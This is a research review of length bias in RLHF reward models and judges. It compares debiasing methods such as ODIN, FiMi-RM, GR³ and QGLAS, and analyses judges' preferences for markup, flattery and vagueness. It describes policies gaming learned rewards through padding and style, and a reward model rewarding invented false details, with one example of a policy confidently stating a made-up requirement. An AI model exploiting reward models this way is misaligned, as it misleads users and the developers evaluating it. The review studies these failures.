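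Reward models can give the same false impression. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4o to rewrite answers so that only one attribute, such as length, changed. Since a rewrite also fixes typos and alters the style, GPT-4o then rewrote each result back again, and the study compared the two rewritten versions so that the side effects largely cancelled. Length had a much smaller effect on several leading reward models by this measure than by a plain comparison of long and short answers. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. This seems too strong as a general claim, because the answers from Singhal and colleagues' policies did get longer, and on WebGPT most of the added length brought no benefit. But the *RATE* result is a good reason not to treat a correlation between score and length as the amount of bias to remove.

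More preference data would not settle the question. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions can explain the same comparisons, so a feature that contributes to quality can look the same as one that is only correlated with it. People may also want length for its own sake. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) presents a method for removing the correlation between length and reward, but notes in its limitations section that zero may not be the right target, since users sometimes ask for longer and more detailed answers.

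### Do the old shares still hold?

Nobody appears to have repeated the bucket analysis with a current reward model. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency*, a 2026 paper on models that take images as well as text, still cites the length-only reward from 2023 as the cleanest precedent.

The nearest modern counterpart is *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which compares ordinary GRPO with a length-aware reward, using the 2025 reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. On Arena-Hard-Auto, ordinary GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers and brought its score to 90.6. With the length-aware reward, the model scored slightly higher and its answers grew very little. For the smaller Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, ordinary GRPO lengthened the average answer from 737 to 1,993 tokens, and the extra text lowered the score from 40.1 to 33.9. With the length-aware reward, Qwen3-4B scored 44.1 and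 averaged 859 tokens.

Qwen3-8B improved substantially while its answers stayed almost the same length, which would be surprising if only 2% of what the reward model rewarded was unrelated to length. But the experiment does not provide a new estimate of that share, because a benchmark score at the end of training does not show how much of ordinary GRPO's gain in reward came from longer answers.

Reward models may also have become less sensitive to length. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports correlations between score and length of 0.27 and 0.30 for two Skywork reward models, well below the 2023 figures of 0.55 to 0.72. The comparison is rough because the newer figures use a different kind of correlation and different answers. Some correlation remained even though the developers had trained these models to have no length bias. A weaker correlation also does not keep answers short, since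 Qwen3-8B's answers doubled in length while it was learning from a Skywork model.

Length also grows under a newer kind of reward, in which a model checks each answer against a list of criteria. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with meeting the criteria that require something to be absent. This is only a correlation, but rewarding a policy for each item it includes would clearly encourage it to include more. Some of the added text is what the criteria require, but it also contains more factual claims, each of which may be wrong.

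## Are policies trained under length control better, or only shorter?

If judges prefer a policy that writes shorter answers than its rival, a bias toward long answers cannot explain their choice. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) got this result with human judges in *Loose lips sink ships*. They used PPO to train a small LLaMA model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless conversations (HH), once with an ordinary reward model and once with a length-debiased one.

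The debiased version used a large and a much smaller reward model, trained together on the same comparisons. Noise was added to the small model's input so that it could learn little beyond crude cues such as length. The small model was then discarded, and the policy was trained on the large model's scores.

### What human raters preferred

The debiased policy's answers averaged 586 characters. The table shows how often the policy won, counting a tie as half a win. AlpacaFarm is the panel of simulated annotators that Singhal and colleagues also used.

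| Opponent | Opponent's average length | Human raters | AlpacaFarm | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 689 | 57.5% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Starting model | 513 | 54.2% | 59.4% | 56.4% |

People preferred the debiased policy to ordinary PPO even though its answers were 15% shorter. Shen and colleagues say they used a limited sample but do not give the number of raters or prompts. If ties were rare, it would take about 170 comparisons to distinguish a 57.5% win rate from chance, and about 540 for a 54.2% win rate.

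Ordinary PPO also seems to have been a weak baseline. The debiased policy beat it by a wider margin than it beat the starting model, so ordinary PPO had probably made the model slightly worse. The Bradley-Terry formula gives ordinary PPO an estimated win rate of about 47% against the starting model, and the two automatic judges' figures give nearly the same estimate. Most of the debiased policy's lead over ordinary PPO may come from avoiding this decline. The debiased policy improved only slightly on the starting model, and its answers were longer than the starting model's.

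The debiasing was also mild. On the evaluation data, the rank correlation between score and length fell only from 0.18 to 0.14. When Shen and colleagues scored both policies' HH answers with five reward models, four, including two debiased ones, put ordinary PPO slightly ahead. The raters disagreed with these scores, which is a reason to collect human judgments.

*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) controlled for length more carefully, by pairing policies with about the same average length. One policy in each pairing was trained on a debiased reward model, also called ODIN, and the other on an ordinary reward model plus a length penalty. The three pairings were at different lengths between roughly 220 and 265 tokens. Eight college students compared the policies' answers to 60 prompts per pairing, with at least three students rating each pair of answers. They preferred the ODIN policy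 at all three lengths, and its lead grew as the answers got longer.

The students' guidelines listed as criteria the user's intent, clarity, relevance, and "Efficiency and Brevity", which meant avoiding repetition and detail that does not help understanding. The study therefore measured the preferences of people told to mark down padding, which is a sensible instruction but not one that visitors to a chat site receive. The sample is also small. With 60 prompts, a win rate must reach about 63% to differ clearly from chance. The study matched only average lengths, so in any single comparison one answer could still be much longer than the other.

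Both studies used models of about 7 billion parameters from 2023. The results for newer methods, discussed below, come from automatic judges and tests.

### The best score at each length

Chen and colleagues trained many policies with each reward model, using different settings, and plotted each policy's score against its average length. A single run per reward model would not make a fair comparison, because a policy trained with a large β can look concise simply because it has learned little. The upper edge of the plotted points, called the Pareto front, shows the best score a method reached at each length. By this test, one reward model is better than another if its front is higher at the same length.

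GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the starting model, Vicuna-7B, on 300 open-ended prompts. It judged every pair in both orders, because the order can affect its verdict. The measure was

win score = 50 + 100 × (wins − losses) / number of prompts

A policy with 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties has a win score of 70. The score can exceed 100, so it is not a percentage of wins. The 57.5% that Shen and colleagues' raters gave the debiased policy would be a win score of 65.

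The ODIN reward model gives each answer two scores, and their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. Training pushes one score to correlate with length and the other not to. The developer then drops the length score and trains the policy on the other.

At 210 tokens and above, the ODIN policies had the higher edge under both PPO and a simpler algorithm, ReMax. The policies trained on the ordinary reward model came from a larger search, which included length penalties and caps on the reward. This makes the ODIN result more convincing, because a larger search tends to raise the edge by luck alone: the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than the best of a few. A length penalty on the ordinary reward model also raised the edge, but by less.

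In one of the paper's examples, a policy trained with a length penalty still padded its answer. When asked to prove that 3 + 5 = 9, the ODIN policy replied in 18 tokens that this is incorrect and that the sum is 8. The policy trained with a length penalty gave the same correction but used 69 tokens, because it added that it was glad to have helped and invited more questions. Chen and colleagues picked the example, so it cannot show how common such endings were.

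Four other tests had fixed right answers and covered reasoning, reading, general knowledge and common misconceptions. At three matched lengths, the ODIN policy scored higher in 10 of the 12 comparisons, always by less than one point. These results rule out a large hidden loss of ability. They give little sign of a gain, though the training data did not target these abilities.

The reward model itself still chose correctly in only 45% of the cases where people had preferred the shorter answer, compared with 82% where they had preferred the longer one. The ordinary reward model chose correctly in 39% of the cases where the shorter answer was preferred. Yet the new model's scores had almost no correlation with length. One possible reason is that Chen and colleagues calculated the correlation over batches that mix different prompts, while a policy learns from differences between answers to the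 same prompt. Another is that longer answers in this dataset were often better, in which case some of the gap in accuracy should remain.

### What happened when others tested ODIN

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* compares ODIN with a newer method, FiMi-RM, which allows for a nonlinear relationship between score and length. In the ordinary reward model the paper examined, scores rose steeply with length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off or, in some cases, fell slightly. A linear correction would therefore remove too little of length's effect on the scores of short answers and too much for long ones. FiMi-RM trains a small network to predict the score from length alone, then trains the reward model to match people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction.

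The table gives length-controlled win rates against the starting model on AlpacaEval, with the average number of tokens in brackets.

| Reward model | DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | DPO, Gemma2-9B | Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | Best-of-8, Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.6% (254) | 57.4% (267) | 68.3% (148) | 62.9% (179) |
| With length penalty | 57.7% (227) | 57.8% (250) | 69.2% (144) | 62.7% (158) |
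| ODIN | 58.9% (244) | 58.0% (214) | 71.4% (115) | 63.5% (168) |
| FiMi-RM | 62.2% (174) | 59.5% (189) | 72.6% (125) | 66.7% (123) |

Under DPO, ODIN leads the ordinary reward model by 0.4 points with one model and 0.6 with the other. On a benchmark of 805 instructions, differences that small could easily be chance. The original experiment used the reward model in a very different way, so these results are not necessarily a failure to reproduce it.

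Chen and colleagues had the policy write new answers throughout training, and the reward model scored all of them. In the DPO experiment, the reward model only labeled which of two existing answers was better in each of 8,000 pairs. If two reward models rank 90% of the pairs the same way, 90% of the training data is identical. DPO also tends to lengthen answers by itself, and the ODIN labels did little to prevent this for Qwen2.5-7B. In best-of-8, where the reward model picks the answer directly, ODIN led by 3.1 points with the same model. Chen and colleagues also compared the best of many runs at each length, while the DPO experiment used the same settings for every reward model.

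FiMi-RM did better than ODIN in all four columns. The most persuasive figure is the win rate without length adjustment, which the table omits. For Qwen2.5-7B under DPO, it rose from 61.7% with the ordinary reward model to 67.3% with FiMi-RM, while the answers became 31% shorter. Unadjusted AlpacaEval win rates are strongly biased toward long answers, as Dubois and colleagues showed by changing only the prompt, so some other feature of the shorter answers must have raised the win rate.

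The policies trained with FiMi-RM also did slightly better on IFEval, where a program checks whether a response follows all the instructions in a prompt, so a judge's preferences don't affect the score. Accuracy rose from 17.4% to 19.0% with Qwen2.5-7B and from 18.0% to 19.6% with Gemma2-9B.

### Better than which policy?

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* gives two answers to whether length control improves a policy. It added a per-token penalty to the DPO objective and trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on HH conversations and TL;DR summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared 256 responses from each policy with the human-preferred responses in the dataset.

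The main result is a gain in win rate of up to 20% on conversations and 15% on summaries, after controlling for length. It compares policies with a small β and a length penalty to policies with a large β and no penalty. The two groups wrote answers of similar length. When β stayed the same and only the penalty was added, the win rate rose mildly on conversations and fell slightly on summaries, and neither change was statistically significant.

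The two comparisons answer different questions. The first compares two ways to reach a chosen answer length, which are keeping the whole policy close to the reference policy and letting it move freely while penalizing length. Penalizing length works much better. This is to be expected, since the policies trained with the penalty had a higher KL divergence from the reference policy and so had more room to learn.

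The second comparison is the relevant one for judging how the penalty affects quality. The penalty made answers much shorter and changed the win rate little, if at all. That is still a favorable result, because GPT-4 tends to rate longer answers higher and so should have marked the penalised policies down. If it did, something else about their answers must have improved to compensate. But 256 prompts are too few to rule out a moderate loss, since the 90% margin of error is about 5 points for one win rate and about 7 for the difference between two.

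The result also depends on when training stops. In one pair of runs with the same β, both trained on conversations, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers in the first tenth of a pass through the data. Its win rate peaked there, while its answer length and KL divergence kept growing. The run with the length penalty improved steadily. After two passes, it had a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, with answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

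The penalised policy had drifted less, so the extra room to drift that helped in the first comparison cannot explain this difference. The study suggests that ordinary DPO learns the easy cue of length first and then fails to learn harder ones. Stopping ordinary DPO at its early peak would have made the difference smaller.

With Microsoft's Phi-2 at the same β, the penalty had little effect. It reduced the average answer from 276 tokens to 269 and raised the score on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations, from 6.48 to 6.50.

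The penalty also did not remove the link between length and the reward that DPO learns implicitly. This reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's probability under the trained policy to its probability before training. It had little or no positive correlation with length on the dataset's answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the policies wrote themselves, even for policies trained with the penalty.

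Some of that correlation is arithmetic, because the implicit reward sums a term for every token, and these terms are positive on average for tokens sampled from the policy. So longer answers would tend to get a higher total even if the policy had no bias toward length.

### Removing growth or going below the starting length

In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, the length-controlled Qwen3-8B policy outscored both baselines, so its improvement doesn't depend on which one is used. It scored 15.6 points above the starting model at about the same length, and slightly above ordinary GRPO at half the length.

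The smaller Qwen3-4B shows much the same pattern. The length-aware reward, called GR³, raised its Arena-Hard-Auto score from 66.6 to 85.9 and its average length from 1,139 tokens to 1,377. Ordinary GRPO reached 85.8 with 2,374 tokens, so the nearly 1,000 tokens it added beyond GR³'s average did not improve the score.

During training with GR³, answers first grew and then shrank. The study interprets this as the model first learning to answer well and later learning to cut unnecessary text. Much stronger length control made answers far shorter but gave little improvement over the starting model.

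In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) re-ran GR³ alongside their own method, QGLAS, and found a larger loss of quality from GR³ than the earlier study did. They tested the policies on IFBench, which measures whether answers follow precise instructions, and on hard prompts and creative writing, which a judge built on GPT-4.1 scored.

| Model and training | IFBench | Hard prompts | Creative writing | Average tokens |
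|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, start | 29.2 | 15.6 | 16.5 | 3,792 |
| Ordinary training | 26.9 | 21.0 | 48.2 | 4,207 |
| GR³ | 25.1 | 17.1 | 45.5 | 2,824 |
| QGLAS | 26.0 | 20.4 | 50.5 | 2,845 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash, start | 53.0 | 28.3 | 47.5 | 6,571 |
| Ordinary training | 40.1 | 60.2 | 80.6 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 36.6 | 50.0 | 78.8 | 4,780 |
| QGLAS | 39.0 | 59.3 | 81.8 | 4,904 |

Averaged over the three benchmarks, GR³ kept 75.5% of the gain from ordinary training with Qwen3-4B and 70.2% with GLM-4.7-Flash. QGLAS kept 102.0% and 98.4% at nearly the same length. With Qwen3-4B, QGLAS beat GR³ by 2.0 to 4.1 points in each of three repeated training runs.

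The two accounts of GR³ conflict less than they seem to. In the first study, ordinary training doubled the length of answers, and GR³ mostly prevented this growth. In the second, ordinary training added only about 10%, and the GR³ setting in the table cut the total length to about a quarter below the models' starting point.

Removing tokens that training has just added is easier than shortening a model's normal answers. With a weaker setting, GR³ left Qwen3-4B 8% below its starting length and achieved 94% of the gain from uncontrolled training. The weakest setting of QGLAS left it 4% below its starting length and achieved 111% of that gain, so at that length the controlled policy was better than the uncontrolled one.

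These counts include the model's reasoning before the answer, which a reader may never see, so a one-third cut in total tokens doesn't necessarily mean the answers became a third shorter. The first study used Qwen3 without this reasoning, which is another reason not to compare the percentages directly.

Weng and colleagues trace part of GR³'s loss to answers that it discourages despite their quality. As in GRPO, what counts in training is whether an answer scores above its group's average. Take three invented answers to one prompt, with GR³ at the strength used in the table:

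| Answer | Tokens | Original score | Score after GR³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| B | 100 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| C | 200 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Average | 200 | 0.56 | 0.43 |

Answer A is the best of the three, but the adjustment puts it below the average, so training pushes the policy away from it. In stored answers from real training runs, such reversals affected 5% of answers scored by a reward model and 12% on average across three sources of reward. When Weng and colleagues stopped updating on reversed answers, GR³ with Qwen3-4B kept 86.8% of the gain instead of 75.5%, at almost the same length.

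QGLAS prevents reversals by comparing the original scores first. It then gives a bonus only to answers that score above average and are shorter than the other above-average answers. Answer B would get a bonus, A would keep its advantage, and C would gain nothing from being shorter than A. The bonus is larger when the good answers have similar scores.

The results behind these averages differ widely between benchmarks. With Qwen3-4B, about nine tenths of the total gain from ordinary training came from creative writing. QGLAS achieved 107% of that creative writing gain and 88% of the gain on the hard prompts, where GR³ achieved only 27%. A developer who cares mainly about hard questions would lose little of the gain with QGLAS but most of it with GR³.

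Another reason for caution with these re-runs is that ODIN and GR³ each did well in the study that introduced them and worse in a study that introduced a competitor. Researchers usually know their own method best, and each comparison also changed the models, the data or the algorithm.

### When the judge likes what the reward model likes

Matching lengths rules out length as the explanation for a higher score, but it does not show that the answers are better, because the judge and the reward model may share other preferences. If both score confident answers higher, for example, a policy trained under length control could win more comparisons by sounding more confident, without becoming longer or more helpful. This would look like an improvement on ODIN's plot, in the length-controlled win rate and in GR³'s unchanged token counts.

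The overlap is plausible for the chat results with GR³, because the training prompts came from human preference data collected on Chatbot Arena and the benchmark also builds on crowdsourced prompts. The 15.6-point gain at constant length could reflect more accurate and complete answers, or a style that such judges like.

The evidence for length control is more solid when a program or an answer key grades the responses. The GR³ study also trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on mathematics problems with known answers. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students, the model trained with ordinary GRPO solved 57.1% of the problems using 11,079 tokens on average, while the model trained with GR³ solved 60.1% using 7,923. On a programming benchmark, GR³ scored slightly lower than GRPO, at 41.6 against 42.4, but used about a third fewer tokens. So a policy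 can write much shorter responses with little or no loss of ability. But these experiments rewarded correctness directly, so there was no preference for lists or confident wording to exploit, and the results are only weak evidence about what happens with a learned reward model.

The chat results are less encouraging on IFBench, which uses instructions that a program can verify. For both of Weng and colleagues' models, ordinary training raised the two scores given by GPT-4.1 but lowered the IFBench score, by 2.3 points for Qwen3-4B and 12.9 for GLM-4.7-Flash. QGLAS lowered the IFBench score by about one point more than ordinary training did for each model, so length control caused little of the loss but did not reverse any of it.

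Weng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with rewards from a language model, which either checked answers against a list of criteria or gave an overall grade. This raised the IFBench score from 29.2 to about 33, and QGLAS kept it there while removing more than a quarter of the tokens. Creative writing scores reached only 29 and 24, compared with 48 under the reward model.

The reward that produced by far the largest gain with the GPT-4.1 judge was also the one that made the policy worse at following instructions. This fits the idea that the reward model and the judge favor similar qualities, though good creative writing and strict compliance may be different skills. Either way, the 102% retention figure measures how much of the gain was kept, not how valuable the gain was.

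An example from the DPO study shows how a judge can reward the wrong thing in a short answer. A user asks whether anyone can drive a U-Haul, a rental truck for moving house. Ordinary DPO produced a long reply that drifted into plastic packaging and the environment. The policy trained with a length penalty said in two sentences that renting one requires a licence and at least 2.5 years of driving experience.

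The study presents this as a success because GPT-4 preferred the short answer, but not the long one, to the answer in the dataset. The short answer dropped the padding, but it won while confidently stating a precise experience requirement that appears to be invented, as U-Haul rents trucks to licensed drivers from the age of 18.

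## What do people and AI judges still favour when lengths are equal?

GPT-4 voted for the two-sentence answer about renting a U-Haul for some reason other than length. Researchers have studied what else judges favour by adjusting votes for differences in length and by rewriting answers to change one feature at a time. This work uses existing answers, so it shows what a policy could exploit under length control. A policy will not learn to exploit a feature the judge favours if it never tries that feature during training.

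### What Chatbot Arena voters reward

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, an analysis that the organisers of Chatbot Arena published in August 2024, set out to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The site ranks models by fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to visitors' votes. LMSYS added four features of the answers to the formula. One was length, and the others were the numbers of headers, list items and bold passages in Markdown, the simple markup that chat sites display as formatted text. Each feature entered as a relative difference between the two answers,

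(feature of A − feature of B) / (feature of A + feature of B)

which LMSYS then put on a common scale. In April 2025 Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer. The coefficients were:

| Feature | Markup only, 2024 | Length and markup, 2024 | With emoji and tone, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | – | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Headers | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.029 |
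| List items | 0.111 | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Bold | 0.056 | 0.019 | 0.014 |

Assuming the units are standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal answer wins 56% of the time, while an answer one standard deviation ahead in list items wins 51%. Much of the apparent preference for markup in the first column was a preference for length, since longer answers tend to contain more of everything. Adding length to the regression cut the coefficient for lists by almost three quarters.

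A language model sorted the answers into five classes by tone. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, the same as headers, while neutral and negative tones had −0.026 and −0.043. The coefficient for emoji was practically zero, so the emoji in the experimental version of Llama 4 probably helped it less than its enthusiastic tone did. After the adjustment for style and tone, that model and Grok-3 fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

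Before any adjustment, very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes, and very negative answers did so in 54%. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suspect that the result for negative answers comes from users who ask the model to make fun of them.

### Why a small coefficient can still matter

The markup coefficients are about a tenth of the one for length, which makes markup look harmless. The 2024 leaderboard suggests otherwise:

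| Model | Rank without adjustment | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for length and markup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 18 |

Adding markup to a regression that already included length moved three of these models another three or four places. Leaderboard scores are close together, so an advantage of a percentage point or two per comparison can move a model several ranks.

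We can also learn little from the coefficient about extreme use of a feature. Against a rival with no lists, answers with one list item and with forty both get the highest possible relative difference, so the regression can't be used to predict how voters would react to a policy that turns everything into bullets.

Averages also hide differences between tasks and between people. Voters may like lists in a recipe but dislike them in a letter of condolence, and the two preferences would partly cancel. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had more weight in participants' ratings than any other feature, but it had less weight for those who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations.

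Policies usually train on a reward model's scores rather than directly on votes, and the reward model can exaggerate a weak preference, as WebGPT's did with length. Even without exaggeration, a small reward weight on a feature can change that feature a lot in the policy's outputs when the KL penalty coefficient β is low.

A coefficient can also overstate a bias. LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational, so some of the value of fuller content may be counted as a preference for length, as it could be in Lee and colleagues' adjustment. Similarly, the coefficient for lists may include the benefit of using a numbered list to separate the steps of an explanation.

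### A second leaderboard

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar ranking with different voters. Scale's own chat application offers users a second reply from a hidden rival model mid-conversation. The prompts are therefore mostly everyday questions and small talk, with coding at 12%. Users favoured replies that were longer, had more Markdown elements and took longer to load, in a regression that included all three features.

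Before any adjustment, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than their rival won 20% of the time, and those 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Adjusting for markup alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. The version of o3 that Scale used formatted its answers inconsistently, and voters seem to have marked it down for that. With all the adjustments applied, o3 was back in ninth place, because those for length and loading time cancelled out that gain.

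The preference for slow answers is odd. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but warns that the regression may have missed another feature that slow answers share. An apparent preference for markup could likewise reflect a missed feature.

*What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes on a French site, shows how much a feature's estimated effect depends on what else the regression includes. In one set of comparisons, bold text was associated with 20.4% higher odds of winning when the regression included only formatting, but 11.0% higher odds when it also included length and language. Even so, the effects of bold text and varied vocabulary changed the least between analyses.

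### Rewriting one feature at a time

A more direct method is to change only the style of an answer and keep its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made answers longer, more structured, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer (mentioning many points without giving detail on any). Like Reber and colleagues, they compared two GPT-4o rewrites of each answer instead of comparing a rewrite with the original.

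Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Four open reward models and three AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose between the same versions. The models preferred the version with more of the feature in more than 60% of cases. They disagreed with the majority of the people in about 40% of cases, which is the study's measure of miscalibration. On average, people were slightly less likely to choose a version with more of the feature (correlation −0.12), while a strong reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

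The averages combine very different cases. Reward models chose the longer version in 60% of pairs, compared with 34% for people, and the version with more jargon in 48%, compared with 21% for people. They also chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did. AI judges were the outliers on flattery, preferring it in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who uses such a judge to check whether length control worked could therefore mistake flattery for improvement.

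Structure was the exception, because reward models chose the more structured version in 89.5% of pairs and people did so about as often. A policy that learned to structure its answers would therefore please readers, at least on the short, single-sentence questions in this test.

That figure is hard to reconcile with the Chatbot Arena results, where extra list items barely helped. The results probably differ because two models on the Arena usually give answers with different content, which matters more to voters than layout. Two rewrites of one answer have the same content, so judges choose by layout. Bharadwaj and colleagues also suggest that isolating a feature makes people notice it more. The rewritten pairs may be a better guide to how a trained policy will behave. In GRPO, for example, the competing answers come from one policy and often have similar content.

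The pairs match only roughly in length. The pairs that test length differ by design, and in the paper's example of jargon, the technical version has 15 words and the plain one has nine. The instructions for the vagueness pairs asked for similar length, so vagueness is the clearest case of a preference that would remain under length control. However, the judges for those pairs were three of the paper's authors, because the questions needed expert knowledge.

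### Training a reward model out of a preference

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to weaken these preferences. They took training pairs in which neither answer showed a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward model further to prefer the answer without it. The model's average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and its score on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

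| Feature | Change in choosing the amplified version | Change in disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15 | −3 (−18 to +11) |
| Structure | −10 | +5 (−5 to +15) |
| Jargon | −26 | −17 (−31 to −3) |
| Flattery | −8 | +4 (−11 to +19) |
| Vagueness | −30 | −23 (−36 to −9) |

Only jargon and vagueness show a clear gain in agreement. For length, the rate at which the reward model chose the longer version moved much closer to people's rate, but the model disagreed with them on almost as many pairs as before. It had learned to pick long answers less often without learning which long answers people dislike. The correction would look successful if we measured only the overall preference for length.

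The reward models already chose structured answers about as often as people did, and flattering answers less often. Training meant to remove excess preference for these features therefore moved the models away from human choices, which a developer may want in the case of flattery.

The results also do not show whether training against one feature makes a reward model rely more on another. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained one set of models against length, jargon and vagueness together, and all three preferences fell. Because that training targeted all three, it cannot show how length control alone would affect the preferences for jargon and vagueness.

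### Correct answers in a plain style

A reward model's bias toward markup matters less if the model still scores correct answers above incorrect ones. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with about 1,300 prompts on chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt has a correct and an incorrect answer, each written in three versions: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. A reward model passes a comparison if it scores the correct answer higher.

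The nine possible pairings give three measures. Both answers have the same style in the normal comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in the easy ones, and the wrong answer does in the hard ones. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, the best model at the time, scored 89.0% on the easy comparisons, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones. Changing only the style of the answers therefore lowered its accuracy from well above the 50% expected from guessing to slightly below it.

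SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct was an exception. It scored 57.5% on the easy comparisons and 69.4% on the hard ones, so it seems to have favoured the plainer answer. A length penalty designed for the typical reward model would have made SOLAR worse.

The two detailed versions look like a test of markup at equal length. GPT-4o made the plain version by removing the Markdown from the formatted one, with instructions to leave the content alone. But the lengths of the correct answers show that it often cut more than symbols:

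| Prompts | Detailed, plain text | Detailed, with Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 351 tokens | 423 tokens |
| Safety | 172 | 385 |
| Mathematics | 500 | 720 |
| Code | 628 | 664 |

Only the code answers are close to equal in length. The hard score also averages this pairing with two others in which the correct answer is concise and the wrong one is much longer. *RM-Bench* is therefore good evidence that length and markup together can outweigh correctness, but only weak evidence about markup alone.

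Its 2024 scores are also out of date. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports average scores of 92.8% and 96.0% for two newer 8-billion-parameter models, compared with 70.1% for the best model in the original test. The average weights the three kinds of comparison equally, so a model that averages 92.8% must get at least 78.4% of the hard comparisons right, even if it scores perfectly on the other two kinds.

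### Odd preferences in a strong reward model

The reward model with the 92.8% average still has preferences that benchmarks of length and markup would not reveal. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for them without access to the model's internals. A language model read answers together with their scores and proposed features that the high-scoring ones shared. Other language models then rewrote answers with and without each feature, with instructions not to change the length or content much. The search kept the features that the reward model favoured and a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, disfavoured, then tried variations on them.

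The search covered 20 topics and ended with 17 candidate features from seven of them. In a final test on new prompts, the reward model significantly favoured 10 of the 17 features while the judge significantly disfavoured them. This proportion does not measure how often the reward model goes wrong, because the search had already selected promising candidates. The judge's preferences are also only a stand-in for people's, although Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy checked the candidates by hand and kept only those that seemed undesirable.

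The strangest preference was for triple spaces between words in answers about political opinions. During the search, they raised the score by 0.41 points on average, but the judge preferred them in only 3% of pairs. A more worrying preference was for specific false details when users asked about plausible events that never happened. Adding these details raised the score by 2.52 points, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning under the Bradley-Terry formula, but the judge preferred the result in 16% of pairs.

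The two preferences pose very different risks to a policy in training. With β at 1, the exact solution raises the ratio of triple-spaced to normally spaced answers to about 1.5 times its level in the reference policy, which hardly ever uses triple spacing. The ratio of answers with invented details to answers without them rises about 12-fold, and language models produce such details readily. Length control would do little to stop this, because a false date takes no more words than a true one.

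Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy also tested seven kinds of formatting. On 512 prompts of many types, the reward model favoured only bold text. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it strongly favoured lists as well. Testing only the broad set would have missed this preference for lists in one of the most common kinds of question.

### Is it length or information?

One possible explanation for some of these results is that judges never favoured length itself. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, propose that a judge's opinion of an answer depends on its desirability and its amount of information. Desirability covers qualities, such as correctness and consistency, that do not depend on length. They estimate the amount of information by conditional entropy, which roughly measures how much unpredictable content the answer holds given the question.

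One experiment separated length from information by having GPT-4 compare altered answers with its own normal ones. Repeating the same answer three times tripled the length without adding information, and the result won less than half the time. Answers that GPT-4 had padded with broad, unrelated detail did much worse than normal ones. Detailed answers, which contained more information, beat normal answers, and concise ones lost. Length alone did not make this judge prefer an answer, so a policy could not have exploited it with the crudest padding.

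The distinction has limits because entropy doesn't measure whether an answer is true or useful. Even an invented quotation counts as added information. In one of the paper's examples, a user only wanted to know whether a tweet was offensive. GPT-4 preferred a very long discussion, while people preferred the shorter answer. In another comparison, where the answers were similar in length, GPT-4 and the people agreed.

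Hu and colleagues turned this into a benchmark that compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length band, for example 200 to 400 words. They tested GPT-4 under three instructions, with its normal answers or the length-matched ones as the opponent:

| Instruction | People, normal opponent | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched opponent | GPT-4 as judge, matched opponent |
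|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

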